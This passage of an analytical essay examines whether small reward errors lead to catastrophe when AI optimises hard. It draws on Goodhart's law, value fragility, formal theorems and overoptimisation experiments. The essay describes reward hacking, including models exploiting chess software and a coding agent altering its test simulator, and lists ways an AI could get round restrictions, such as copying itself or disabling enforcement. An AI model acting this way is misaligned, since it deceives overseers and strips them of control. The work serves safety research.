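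In his example, the instruction defines human values in terms of human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it learns from what people do and takes their warnings seriously. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and finds that, under the definition, the best policy is to give everyone heroin. By then, it learns nothing new when people shout "stop". The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI's uncertainty had prevented the worst consequences.

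Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), likewise say that such effects matter more as the proxy is optimised harder. But harder optimisation doesn't always make a proxy useless. Arbital concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. If a measure and a goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the option with the highest measure is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that the outcome depends on whether the error has a heavy tail.

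The effect can also occur in only one direction. An AI that maximised smiles might fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces, which contain no happiness, but an AI that maximised human happiness would still produce more smiles than there are now, though only a tiny fraction of the number possible.

### Trained systems may not be maximisers

This argument assumes that the system consistently seeks the highest score, which Grace doubts trained systems will do. She uses the term *pseudo-agent* for a machine that pushes towards a goal without always choosing the best way to achieve it. A thermostat is a very simple example. A more elaborate one might also open the windows, and a system close to a true maximiser might build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

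The city's AI could be a pseudo-agent that behaves like a conscientious official. It would repair buses and answer complaints, and it would never consider drugging the water supply, because it didn't learn that kind of behaviour. Grace adds that customers have a reason to prefer such systems. If maximisers do harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, the harm will show up in small ways first, and buyers will want something more predictable. Similarly, employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success by unexpected means.

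One reply is that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, which would turn it into a maximiser over time. Grace answers that an attempted repair can leave the preferences inconsistent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests the outcome depends on how superintelligent systems arise. Systems that rapidly rewrite themselves are likely to become maximisers, while an economy in which many pseudo-agents build new ones may reward reliability instead.

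A better reply is that the search for errors can happen during training. Arbital notes that a method that improves a system by small adjustments still selects from a huge space of possible policies, and will favour those that exploit errors in the reward wherever this raises the score. An AI official that acts only from habit could therefore learn to survey people on payday. But training can only reinforce exploits that occur during training, when the city has a chance to notice them, whereas a maximiser can invent new ones after the city has put it in charge.

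Current systems seem to lie somewhere between these extremes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites an experiment in which reasoning models, including o3, were told to beat a chess engine and often exploited flaws in the chess software once they inferred that they could not win legally. A system with only fixed habits would be unlikely to do this, but a relentless maximiser might not have bothered with legal play at all. Grace also thought in 2022 that most demand might continue to be for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring about anything in the world. Leading developers have since moved towards agents, so her objection now depends on those agents being less single-minded than the argument assumes.

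### Losing one value can cost nearly everything

*Value is Fragile* supports the third premise with examples of a mind that has almost all human values but lacks one. The examples apply easily to the strongest version of the city's AI. If its goal leaves out boredom, it finds the single most satisfying experience and replays it forever. If the goal leaves out contact with reality, residents feel they have found love or made great discoveries, but they haven't. If the goal leaves out consciousness, machines make real discoveries and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

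He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. In *In Praise of Boredom* he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list. He adds that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just those three, so he doesn't think a good future needs an exact copy of human values.

The economist Robin Hanson asked in a comment on *Value is Fragile* whether the universe must then have been terribly lucky to produce human values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. His answer explains the apparent luck, but it doesn't show how much would be lost if those values changed slightly.

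Grace objects that these examples set a value to zero, whereas an AI that learns from data is more likely to get each value slightly wrong. Human faces are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look human. But programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person listing human values might leave one out. Grace suspects that writing such a list seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before deep learning.

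A simple model shows how both can be right. Suppose the AI divides 100 units of effort between residents' comfort, c, and their freedom, f, and the true value of the result is √(c × f). Neither can fully replace the other, so the best division is 50 units each, for a value of 50, and the city starts there. The table shows the true value after the AI has raised its survey score as much as it can, depending on how many units it can move.

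| What the survey score measures | 1 unit | 10 units | 40 units | 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, with comfort weighted slightly too high: c^0.55 × f^0.45 | 49.99 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Both, added together: 0.51c + 0.49f | 49.99 | 49.0 | 30 | 0 |
| Comfort only: c | 49.99 | 49.0 | 30 | 0 |

With the first survey, the AI moves five units and stops, however powerful it is, and the residents lose about half a percent. This is the kind of error Grace expects. With the comfort-only survey, a weak AI does almost no harm and the strongest destroys everything of value, as Yudkowsky predicts. The survey that adds comfort and freedom together is the most troubling, because it includes both values and weights them almost equally. Its only flaw is that more comfort can make up for any loss of freedom, and with a powerful AI this is as bad as leaving freedom out.

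The loss also depends on how far the neglected value can fall, a condition that Neth examines formally in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If a law reserved 20 units for freedom and the AI could not change that law, the true value would never drop below 40.

The analogy with faces also has a weakness, because a program that generates faces produces typical ones, while the city's AI looks for the highest score it can find. A commenter on Arbital's page compares this to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs optimised to fool a neural network. A network may recognise ordinary faces very well and still respond most strongly to an image that no person would call a face. So a learned concept of satisfaction might be good enough for an AI that imitates satisfying weeks but useless to one that looks for the most satisfying week possible. The third premise therefore depends partly on the second.

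### Optimised hard, or considered for a long time

Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim, which Carlsmith quotes in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. If someone had an exact definition of worthwhile happiness and began to "mutate it", the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. Carlsmith gives the best argument he has seen for this, though he doesn't consider it airtight. Two slightly different sets of values may agree about ordinary choices but disagree about the far more unusual options that extreme optimisation searches. The best possible world by one set of values could then be no better, by the other, than a world picked at random. It is still unclear when and why the two sets would disagree.

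Values can diverge when someone optimises hard for each of them, or when the people who hold them reflect for a long time, and either can happen without the other. Suppose one person cares slightly more about pleasure and another slightly more about knowledge. After years of thought they might come to agree, even though an AI that optimised the world for either one's present values would create something the other hated. Or they might never agree, yet each might be happy to live in the other's ideal world.

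The third premise is about values that someone optimises hard. Agreement after reflection would save the city only if the AI reflected as people do and then acted on its conclusions. Carlsmith notes that nobody has shown that even humans would agree after reflecting.

He tests the premise by looking at how people disagree. Some of his friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or a life of wonderful experiences inside a machine, both of which Yudkowsky uses as examples of lost value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, have similar backgrounds and ways of thinking. But at the extreme, the classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and the negative utilitarians want an empty universe.

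If slight differences in values always ruined the result, most people's ideal worlds would be worthless to most other people. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks many humans would do far better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. If differences between humans are tolerable, some differences between humans and AIs may be tolerable too. If they are not tolerable even between humans, the danger comes from giving anyone unlimited power to optimise the future, and giving the city's AI a perfect copy of one resident's values would not make it safe for the other residents.

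### When nobody can undo the mistake

A worthless future is a catastrophe only if people can't reverse it. According to MIRI, scientists usually have unlimited time and retries, but researchers have to make a dangerously capable AI safe "on the first critical try".

Kovarik and colleagues describe how an error could become irreversible. Almost anything in the environment can serve as a resource, so a wrong goal gives a powerful agent a reason to take the environment apart. People need that environment to live, and if they are likely to object, the agent has a reason to remove them first. The city might forbid its AI to change the survey or the water supply, but they list four ways around such restrictions:

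- It could persuade residents or organisations to act for it.
- It could copy itself or build another system that the rule doesn't cover.
- It could disable whatever enforces the rule, since that is also part of the world.
- It could do something harmful that nobody had thought to forbid.

A short time horizon weakens the incentive to do any of this, as it did for the project assistant. Grace observes that a player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game should not spend time acquiring resources to play better. But if the city rewards the AI for every future survey, an honest council threatens the AI's score because it might repair the survey.

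Gradual deployment is the natural safeguard, but it fails if people lose the power to reverse the change before they notice the harm. Suppose the AI with the comfort-only survey can move only one unit a month from freedom to comfort. The first month's change lowers the residents' true value by 0.01 points, and the loss grows faster each month. If they notice once it exceeds 5 points, they will notice in month 22, when they still have 90% of the original value. They can then restore the old division if they are still able to overrule the AI. If overruling it takes at least 30 units of freedom, they lose that power in month 21.

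In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano described how this could happen. If people delegate work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they create a collective system much more powerful than themselves. By then they have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them from reversing course. Each step may have been small and voluntary. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because it had other ways to get the work done and the model could not stop it.

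Grace doubts that a single system would become so dominant, because people owe most of their power to knowledge and institutions that societies have built up over time, not to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project, for example, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. She expects that AI systems somewhat more capable than people would mostly sell their work through the existing economy, with their owners keeping the proceeds. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover by very large numbers of systems working together, as Grace acknowledges.

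Competition might also prevent any one goal from dominating. Another commenter on *Value is Fragile* agreed that relentlessly optimising a badly chosen goal would produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if one system gained and kept an overwhelming advantage. Several city AIs with different surveys would have to bargain, and each could report the others' misconduct. But if all the surveys left out freedom, competition would not restore it.

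The comments on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contain a more detailed disagreement about repair. Christiano thought developers could probably build systems that actually avoid killing people by training them to take actions that would lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He reasoned that most ways of tampering with the cameras would involve intermediate steps with some hint of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late, when the videos would still look fine and the underlying problem would be too complicated for people to understand.

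Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, thought such an in-between state would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the earlier damage. If they had already lost the power to reverse the damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He could also imagine a lasting mixed outcome, in which AI systems took over some countries while other countries kept control of their AI.

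So the fourth premise is plausible for a system that already has more power than everyone who might oppose it. Until a system has that much power, the outcome depends on whether people notice the error while they can still act, and a smaller error may take longer to notice.

### Which errors are dangerous at which level of power

The four premises can still fall short of the conclusion, because "a small error leads to catastrophe" has two possible meanings. Kovařík and his co-authors distinguish them by the order of the *quantifiers*, the words "every" and "some":

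- For every wrong goal, there is some level of power at which it is dangerous.
- There is some level of power at which every wrong goal is dangerous.

Suppose the city's survey is accurate except that it gives a perfect score to a few disastrous plans. If one plan in a million is like this, an AI that searches ten million will almost certainly find one. If only one in a trillion is, the same AI has about a one in 100,000 chance of finding one, and it would need to search trillions of plans to be likely to do so. Every error rate above zero becomes dangerous with a wide enough search, so the first statement is true of this example. But any given search is safe if the error rate is low enough, so the second statement is false.

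Kovarik and colleagues' hypothesis, a version of the first statement, is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". "Virtually" allows for exceptions such as the goal of shutting down at once. They stress that the law is not a prediction, because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that someone can accept such a law and remain sceptical about AI risk if they expect that nobody will ever reach the necessary level of optimisation.

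The argument for catastrophe depends on a narrower form of the second statement, covering only the errors that developers are likely to leave in their systems. There must be a level of power at which those errors are dangerous, and AI must reach that level before anyone corrects them. The first statement alone can't support a warning about any particular system, because that system's error may become dangerous only at a level of power far beyond anything that people build.

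The sources for the four premises mostly support the first statement. Goodhart's Curse predicts that a more powerful AI will find smaller loopholes, but it doesn't specify how much power an AI needs to find a loophole of a given size. *Value is Fragile* describes what happens at the limit.

Kovarik and colleagues explain why the missing number is hard to calculate. A model that could test the argument would have to represent people and happiness as made of smaller parts, let the AI take apart almost anything, and include an outcome that stands for extinction. To test whether the AI can disable its restrictions, the model must also place them where the AI can reach them. Each requirement complicates the model, and one that met them all might be too complicated for anyone to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger could be real even if current scientific methods can't detect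 it.

### What approval would change

Suppose the city stops rewarding the AI for survey results and appoints an overseer to rate each action before the AI takes it. Some of her ratings will be wrong, so the first premise still holds. The change is meant to undermine the second and fourth premises.

One objection to the second premise is that the AI no longer searches for whatever produces the highest survey average. It would get no reward next year for having rigged that year's survey, and the overseer would reject the first step of such a plan if she understood it. The errors that matter now are her misjudgements of the actions she rates. But if the AI searches widely enough for the action she would rate highest, Goodhart's Curse applies to her ratings as it did to the survey.

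One reply to the fourth is that training that counts only the current step gives the AI no reason to gain power to protect later scores. The overseer can also stop the AI between steps. Each unit of effort that the AI takes from freedom does more harm than the last, so she has a good chance of seeing the harm before the end. This helps only if she can still stop the AI and the earlier steps have not changed her idea of what residents need.

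The fragility of human values is still a problem. An AI with unlimited power that arranged the whole future to suit the overseer's ratings could produce a world as empty as one arranged to maximise the survey score. Christiano's claim that many interpretations of human preferences are good enough doesn't contradict this, because his agent leaves most questions of value to people who can still change their minds.

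## What has been proved about flawed rewards and unlimited optimisation

Several theorems describe what happens when an agent optimises a flawed reward without limit. They show what has to be true of people's values, the world and the error for this to end badly, and some suggest ways to prevent it. None of them gives the level of power at which a realistic error becomes dangerous.

### Leaving out something people value

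*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes each state of the world by a list of attributes, such as comfort and freedom. People always prefer more of every attribute, but all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. A robot receives a proxy reward that depends on only some of these attributes, and it increases that reward as far as the resources allow.

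In their example, a company runs a recommendation system and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. It puts only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the company puts in the proxy.

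Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this harm has no limit under two conditions. First, any state of the world far enough from the current one, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad. Formally, for every u, the achievable states with a utility of at least u must form a bounded set. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. For any level of utility, if the lowest value that attribute can take is low enough, the robot will end up below that level, however it optimises.

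Suppose the city's AI controls comfort, c, and freedom, f, and resources limit c + f to 4. True utility is 100 − 100 × 2^−c − 100 × 2^−f, so removing one unit of either attribute doubles the loss from its scarcity. A negative f represents active coercion. The proxy measures only comfort, and the city starts with c = 1 and f = 3.

| Comfort (the proxy) | Freedom | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 37.5 |
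| 2 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −6.25 |
| 8 | −4 | about −1,500 |

The first unit helps because comfort was scarce, but the second cancels the gain. After that, the damage depends on how far freedom can fall. If it can't fall below 1, the city ends up no worse off than it was at the start. If it can fall to −10, utility ends at about −102,300.

The first condition matters too. If utility were c + f, every row of the table would have a utility of 4, because extra comfort would always make up for lost freedom. People rarely value things that way, so the first condition is fairly realistic. The second is more doubtful, since laws, physical limits or other people may keep a neglected attribute from falling very far.

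### Letting people revise the proxy

One remedy is to make the AI leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy doesn't name. Any increase in a well-designed proxy is then a real improvement. In the city, this would stop the AI from doing anything, because it can only add comfort by reducing freedom. With more attributes, it could still make trades among the ones the proxy names. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an AI avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

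The other remedy is to let a person replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot can be wasteful, because it could destroy much freedom for a tiny gain in comfort before the first check. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The guarantee therefore assumes an *efficient* robot, which reduces the unnamed attributes no more than its gain in the proxy requires.

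The overseer should then name the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. At the start, moving a unit to comfort gains 25 points and loses 12.5, so comfort is the right proxy. Once the city has 2 units of each, moving another would gain 12.5 and lose 25, so the overseer should stop. If she checks after every unit, the city reaches 50, the best value possible. If she checks only after three units, its value is −6.25.

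Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure improves matters as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person responds. With many attributes, however, it can stop short of the best state. Combining the two remedies fixes this. At each check, the person names the attributes with the highest and lowest return on resources, and the robot holds the rest constant. The process then converges on the best state, provided the robot doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

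### Flawed values that pass a test

An AI that learns from data is more likely to get each value slightly wrong than to leave one out, as Grace argued. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of error. In its model, developers check once that the agent's values resemble human values, which run from 0 to 1, and then deploy the agent without further correction. The agent's values are *η-catastrophic* if unlimited optimisation leaves expected human value no higher than η, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation. They are *catastrophic* if human value ends at its lowest possible level.

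The simplest test limits the number of states that the agent values differently from people. Suppose an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. If the agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, it will cause the crash, even though it is wrong about only one setting.

It takes more mistakes to guarantee the worst result when people consider some states perfect. Values can't exceed 1, so an agent will reliably choose the worst state only if it overrates that state and underrates every perfect one. If ten states out of a million are perfect, that takes 11 mistakes.

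In a second test, developers sample states from a continuous world and check that the agent's values are nearly always close to human ones. However strict the test, some catastrophic value function passes. It matches human values almost everywhere but has a very narrow spike at the state people like least. Limiting the error at every state, as the 2ε bound requires, would rule out such functions, but Cross and colleagues doubt that anyone could check that limit in practice.

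The third test is the closest to Grace's objection, because the proxy includes every attribute that people care about and always increases with each one. The agent can still trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate. In one example, a restaurant's agent is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it serves as many meals as possible, leaving no satisfaction. In general, such an agent could choose any state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. In the city, that includes 8 units of comfort and −4 of freedom, so including freedom in the proxy is not enough to protect it.

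These results show that harmful value functions can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. The narrow spike is artificial. Cross and colleagues considered estimating how likely this is by assuming that training favours simple value functions. But simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe the functions, so the choice of language can make catastrophe look almost certain or almost impossible.

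### Choosing a baseline for catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who gave the three-state example about treating means as ends, have since studied whether a safe reward is feasible at all. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes *deontological* objectives, which score actions directly, such as imitating what people do, from *consequentialist* ones, which score outcomes, such as curing cancer. The attraction of a consequentialist objective is that the designer doesn't need to know how to achieve the outcome.

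The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network will fall over and lie there. The *primordial value* is the best average true reward when a highly capable agent maximises a reward chosen without such information. A superintelligent robot with a random neural network as its reward might rearrange the whole world to maximise that reward. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two values.

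On this account, the danger comes from competence. Suppose an electricity company uses a coding agent to manage its grid software and rewards it for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. Outages would become rarer until there was a catastrophic blackout.

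The three authors later decided that the second baseline was a problem, because it relies on a guess about what an agent with an unrelated goal would do to the world. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), they compare performance with two other values. The *baseline value*, V_base, is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value*, V_orth, is the value of a future that has a very simple description and is unrelated to human preferences. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

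V ≤ η · V_orth + (1 − η) · V_base.

Here η measures how much of the difference the agent has destroyed, whereas Cross and colleagues use η for a level of human value. In *Minecraft*, an orthogonal future might fill every cell with a random block. This would destroy the player's city, but the result would still be far better than a city built to be as horrible as possible. In the paper's small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 or less has destroyed at least half the difference.

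This provides a scale that formal definitions of reward hacking lack. As Marklund and colleagues point out, we can know that two rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense without knowing whether the policy that training produces is harmful. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* identifies policies that do worse than a base policy but doesn't distinguish slightly worse from disastrous. The base policy may also be very good, so a policy can fall short of it and still be useful.

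The new baselines change what should count as a catastrophe. The main theorem of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* doesn't depend on that definition, because it states how much information is needed to reach any threshold in a certain range.

### How much information a safe reward needs

In the model, a designer builds a proxy r̂ to approximate the true reward r*. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy. Theorem 1 states that if the average true reward reaches the threshold V†, then, under assumptions discussed below,

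I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ b).

The left side is the *mutual information* between the two rewards, which measures in bits how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. A designer who communicates through a fixed-length message must send at least that many bits. If the message consists of answers to two-option questions, such as which of two results is better, each answer supplies at most one bit.

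The first factor on the right depends on *attainability*. In each environment that might be the real one, an agent that knew the environment could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging this maximum over all those environments gives one number for each outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

The second factor is a KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one with probability b. The baseline term b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it. With logarithms in base 2,

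KL(V† ‖ b) = V† log(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log((1 − V†)/(1 − b)).

If the threshold is 0.5 and b is 0.001, this is 4.48 − 0.50, or about 4 bits. The table shows how the bound depends on attainability and on b.

| Highest expected attainability, p | Bits needed if b = 0.001 | Bits needed if b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 | 18 |
| One in a thousand | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| One in a million | 4 million | 9 million |

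Making b a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the bound, while making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies it by a thousand.

Marklund and colleagues explain the multiplication with a simple case. Suppose there are a million possible worlds, each with its own set of attainable outcomes, and only one outcome in a thousand is safe. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which world is real, and the agent will then choose the attainable outcome that the proxy scores highest. Without information about the true reward, that outcome is safe 0.1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes about 4 bits of information per world, and the designer has to do it for all million worlds because any of them might be real.

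Four million bits is only half a megabyte, about as much as the plain text of a novel. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be much larger in practice. For the coding agent, an outcome is the complete record of its future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. Any particular record is unlikely to be attainable, so they think the contingency plan might need millions or billions of records.

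This estimate is doubtful because the KL factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how close b is to zero, not on the length of an outcome's description. With a threshold of 0.5, a factor of one terabyte would require b to have nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. If an arbitrary goal produced an average true reward of even 0.001, the factor would be at most about 4 bits, however long the records were. The case for a prohibitive requirement therefore rests mostly on attainability.

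### Where the assumptions matter

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad then reveals nothing about any other blackout, so the designer has to provide information about each one separately. But real reward models generalise from one case to similar ones, which is the main reason for training them.

Theorem 2 allows a limited kind of generalisation, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has exactly the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is the attainability of the easiest group to reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much. In an environment without randomness, if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, the group is no easier to reach than any one of its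 members.

But broad groups are usually easy to reach. "The grid stays up" covers a huge number of different records, and the agent can produce some of them in almost any environment. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6. One such group is enough to make the bound this small, because p is the maximum over all groups. The theorem therefore poses a serious obstacle only if people's values divide outcomes into many unrelated groups that are each hard to reach.

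The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. Marklund and colleagues' later paper gives a reason to doubt this. People want oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there. Their preferences and their environment therefore each carry some information about the other.

Another assumption is that the designer fixes the reward before learning anything about the environment that the true reward doesn't already reveal. This assumption makes the requirement so large in the simple case with a million worlds. If the designer could wait until everyone knew which world was real, she would only have to provide information about that world, and the bound would fall from 4 million bits to 4. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent works. The designer could comment on the agent's behaviour, and the agent could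 ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment itself what people want. They have not proved that this prevents catastrophe and leave the question to future work.

Finally, the agent knows its environment perfectly and finds the best policy for the proxy. Trained systems may not maximise a proxy this way, as Grace argued. Marklund and colleagues call for research on when systems deployed with frozen parameters are safe.

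### Limiting the optimisation

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, shows that imperfect optimisation can be better than none. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. A number λ sets the optimisation pressure. The penalty is the same as the one in RLHF, with λ equal to 1/β. The resulting agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to

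starting probability × e^(λ × proxy reward).

The theorem guarantees that, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better average result than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy made of a little true reward and a lot of random noise. At first, the noise favours good and bad policies equally, so even a faint signal makes the good ones more likely.

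Suppose almost half the starting policies have a true value of 0.6, almost half have 0.4, and the proxy scores both kinds correctly. The remaining one policy in a million is a disaster with a true value of −1, but the proxy scores it 1.

| Optimisation pressure, λ | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.59 |
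| 30 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 40 | 95% | −0.91 |

The average hardly changes between λ = 10 and λ = 20, although the disaster becomes about 60 times as likely. Someone who monitored only typical results would have little warning of what happens at λ = 30. Theorem 3 guarantees that a useful setting exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it or to work out how much can be gained. The setting with the best average may still carry an unacceptable risk of disaster.

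Early stopping limits optimisation by ending the agent's training before it has learned everything it could about its environment. Marklund and colleagues interpret both early stopping and the KL penalty as limits on this learning. In both cases, the developer needs some measure of true reward to decide where to set the limit.

Quantilizing, the middle course that Carey mentioned and Jessica Taylor analysed in 2016, provides a simpler guarantee. Choosing from the top fraction q of the usual actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, then

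expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the usual actions) / q.

In the example, choosing from the top half of the policies gives an average true value of almost exactly 0.6, with a 2 in a million chance of disaster. That average is higher than any in the table, and only the row with no optimisation pressure has a lower chance of disaster. The limit holds however badly the proxy overrates the disaster, whereas the more the proxy overrates a policy, the more likely the KL-penalised agent is to choose it.

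The guarantee depends on the usual actions being safe, and it weakens when the agent chooses repeatedly. If the agent picks from the top 1% of actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as usual. Developers can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but then they need a reliable source of ordinary plans. Quantilizing is also unlikely to select the best actions if people would almost never take them.

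### Which approval-based designs the theorem covers

Theorem 1 can still apply to a reward based on human approval if people are approving outcomes. Marklund and colleagues' example of a proxy is a neural network fitted to people's choices between records of events, as in RLHF. An agent has a consequentialist objective if such a network scores the result of its long task, whether the network learned from raters, written principles or test results. The theorem covers that objective if the other assumptions hold.

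Rating the action itself is different, because an agent can nearly always take the action it chooses. For example, it may be unable to keep every client happy, but it can send an honest message. The designer therefore doesn't need to plan for many possible situations in which different actions are available. Ordinary RLHF on a single reply is close to this case, since the model can produce any reply.

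| Design | What the reward scores | Does Theorem 1 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward model that scores the result of a long task | The outcome | Yes, if its assumptions hold |
| RLHF on a single reply | The reply | Not if raters judge the reply itself, not what follows from it |
| MONA with the overseer's own forecasts | Each step, plus its immediate result | Not the forecasts, but the immediate reward may count if steps are long |
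| MONA with approval based on how the task turned out | The outcome | Yes, if the scoring rule is fixed |
| Christiano's approval-directed agent | The action, as the overseer would judge it | No |

A design that the theorem doesn't cover may still be dangerous, because the overseer can misjudge an action. But she judges one proposed action in an actual situation, and doesn't have to anticipate every outcome a powerful agent might bring about.

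Updating similarly helps because the overseer can wait to see which situations arise. A learned stand-in for her loses this benefit if developers freeze it, because it must then give good ratings in situations that nobody anticipated during training. Byrnes's dilemma about whether to keep correcting an AI's reactions applies here too. The theorem gives a reason to keep correcting them, but if the agent can influence the overseer, her new ratings may no longer reflect what she originally wanted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee depends on the same two conditions, that the agent leaves people free to revise its objective and doesn't change the world faster than they can respond.

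## How the damage from flawed rewards grows in experiments

The theorems about flawed rewards show that enough optimisation can lead to harm. Experiments can measure how much is enough, at least for small systems and mild harms. Researchers have increased the agent's capability, the variety of its training and the optimisation pressure on a fixed reward model. The damage grew gradually in some experiments, while in others it appeared suddenly or spread to behaviour that the flawed reward had never scored.

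### More pressure on a fixed reward model

Plotting true reward against optimisation pressure would require people to judge a huge number of replies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the true reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, they marked the one this "gold" model scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold scores of the language model's replies.

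They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The gold score then followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of replies, so the curve is easy to tabulate. The values α = 1 and β = 0.2 are invented.

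| Replies sampled, n | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 0.50 |

The peak is at about 1,400 replies. Sampling 60,000 loses only 7% of the gain, because the distance grows very slowly with n. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

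Under reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting level at 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, whatever α and β are. The size of the reward model strongly affects where the peak lies, because in these experiments β fell smoothly as the reward models grew, while α stayed nearly the same. If α is 0.5 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak moves from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3, and the best gold score rises from 0.90 to 1.55. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more optimisation before the gold score starts to fall.

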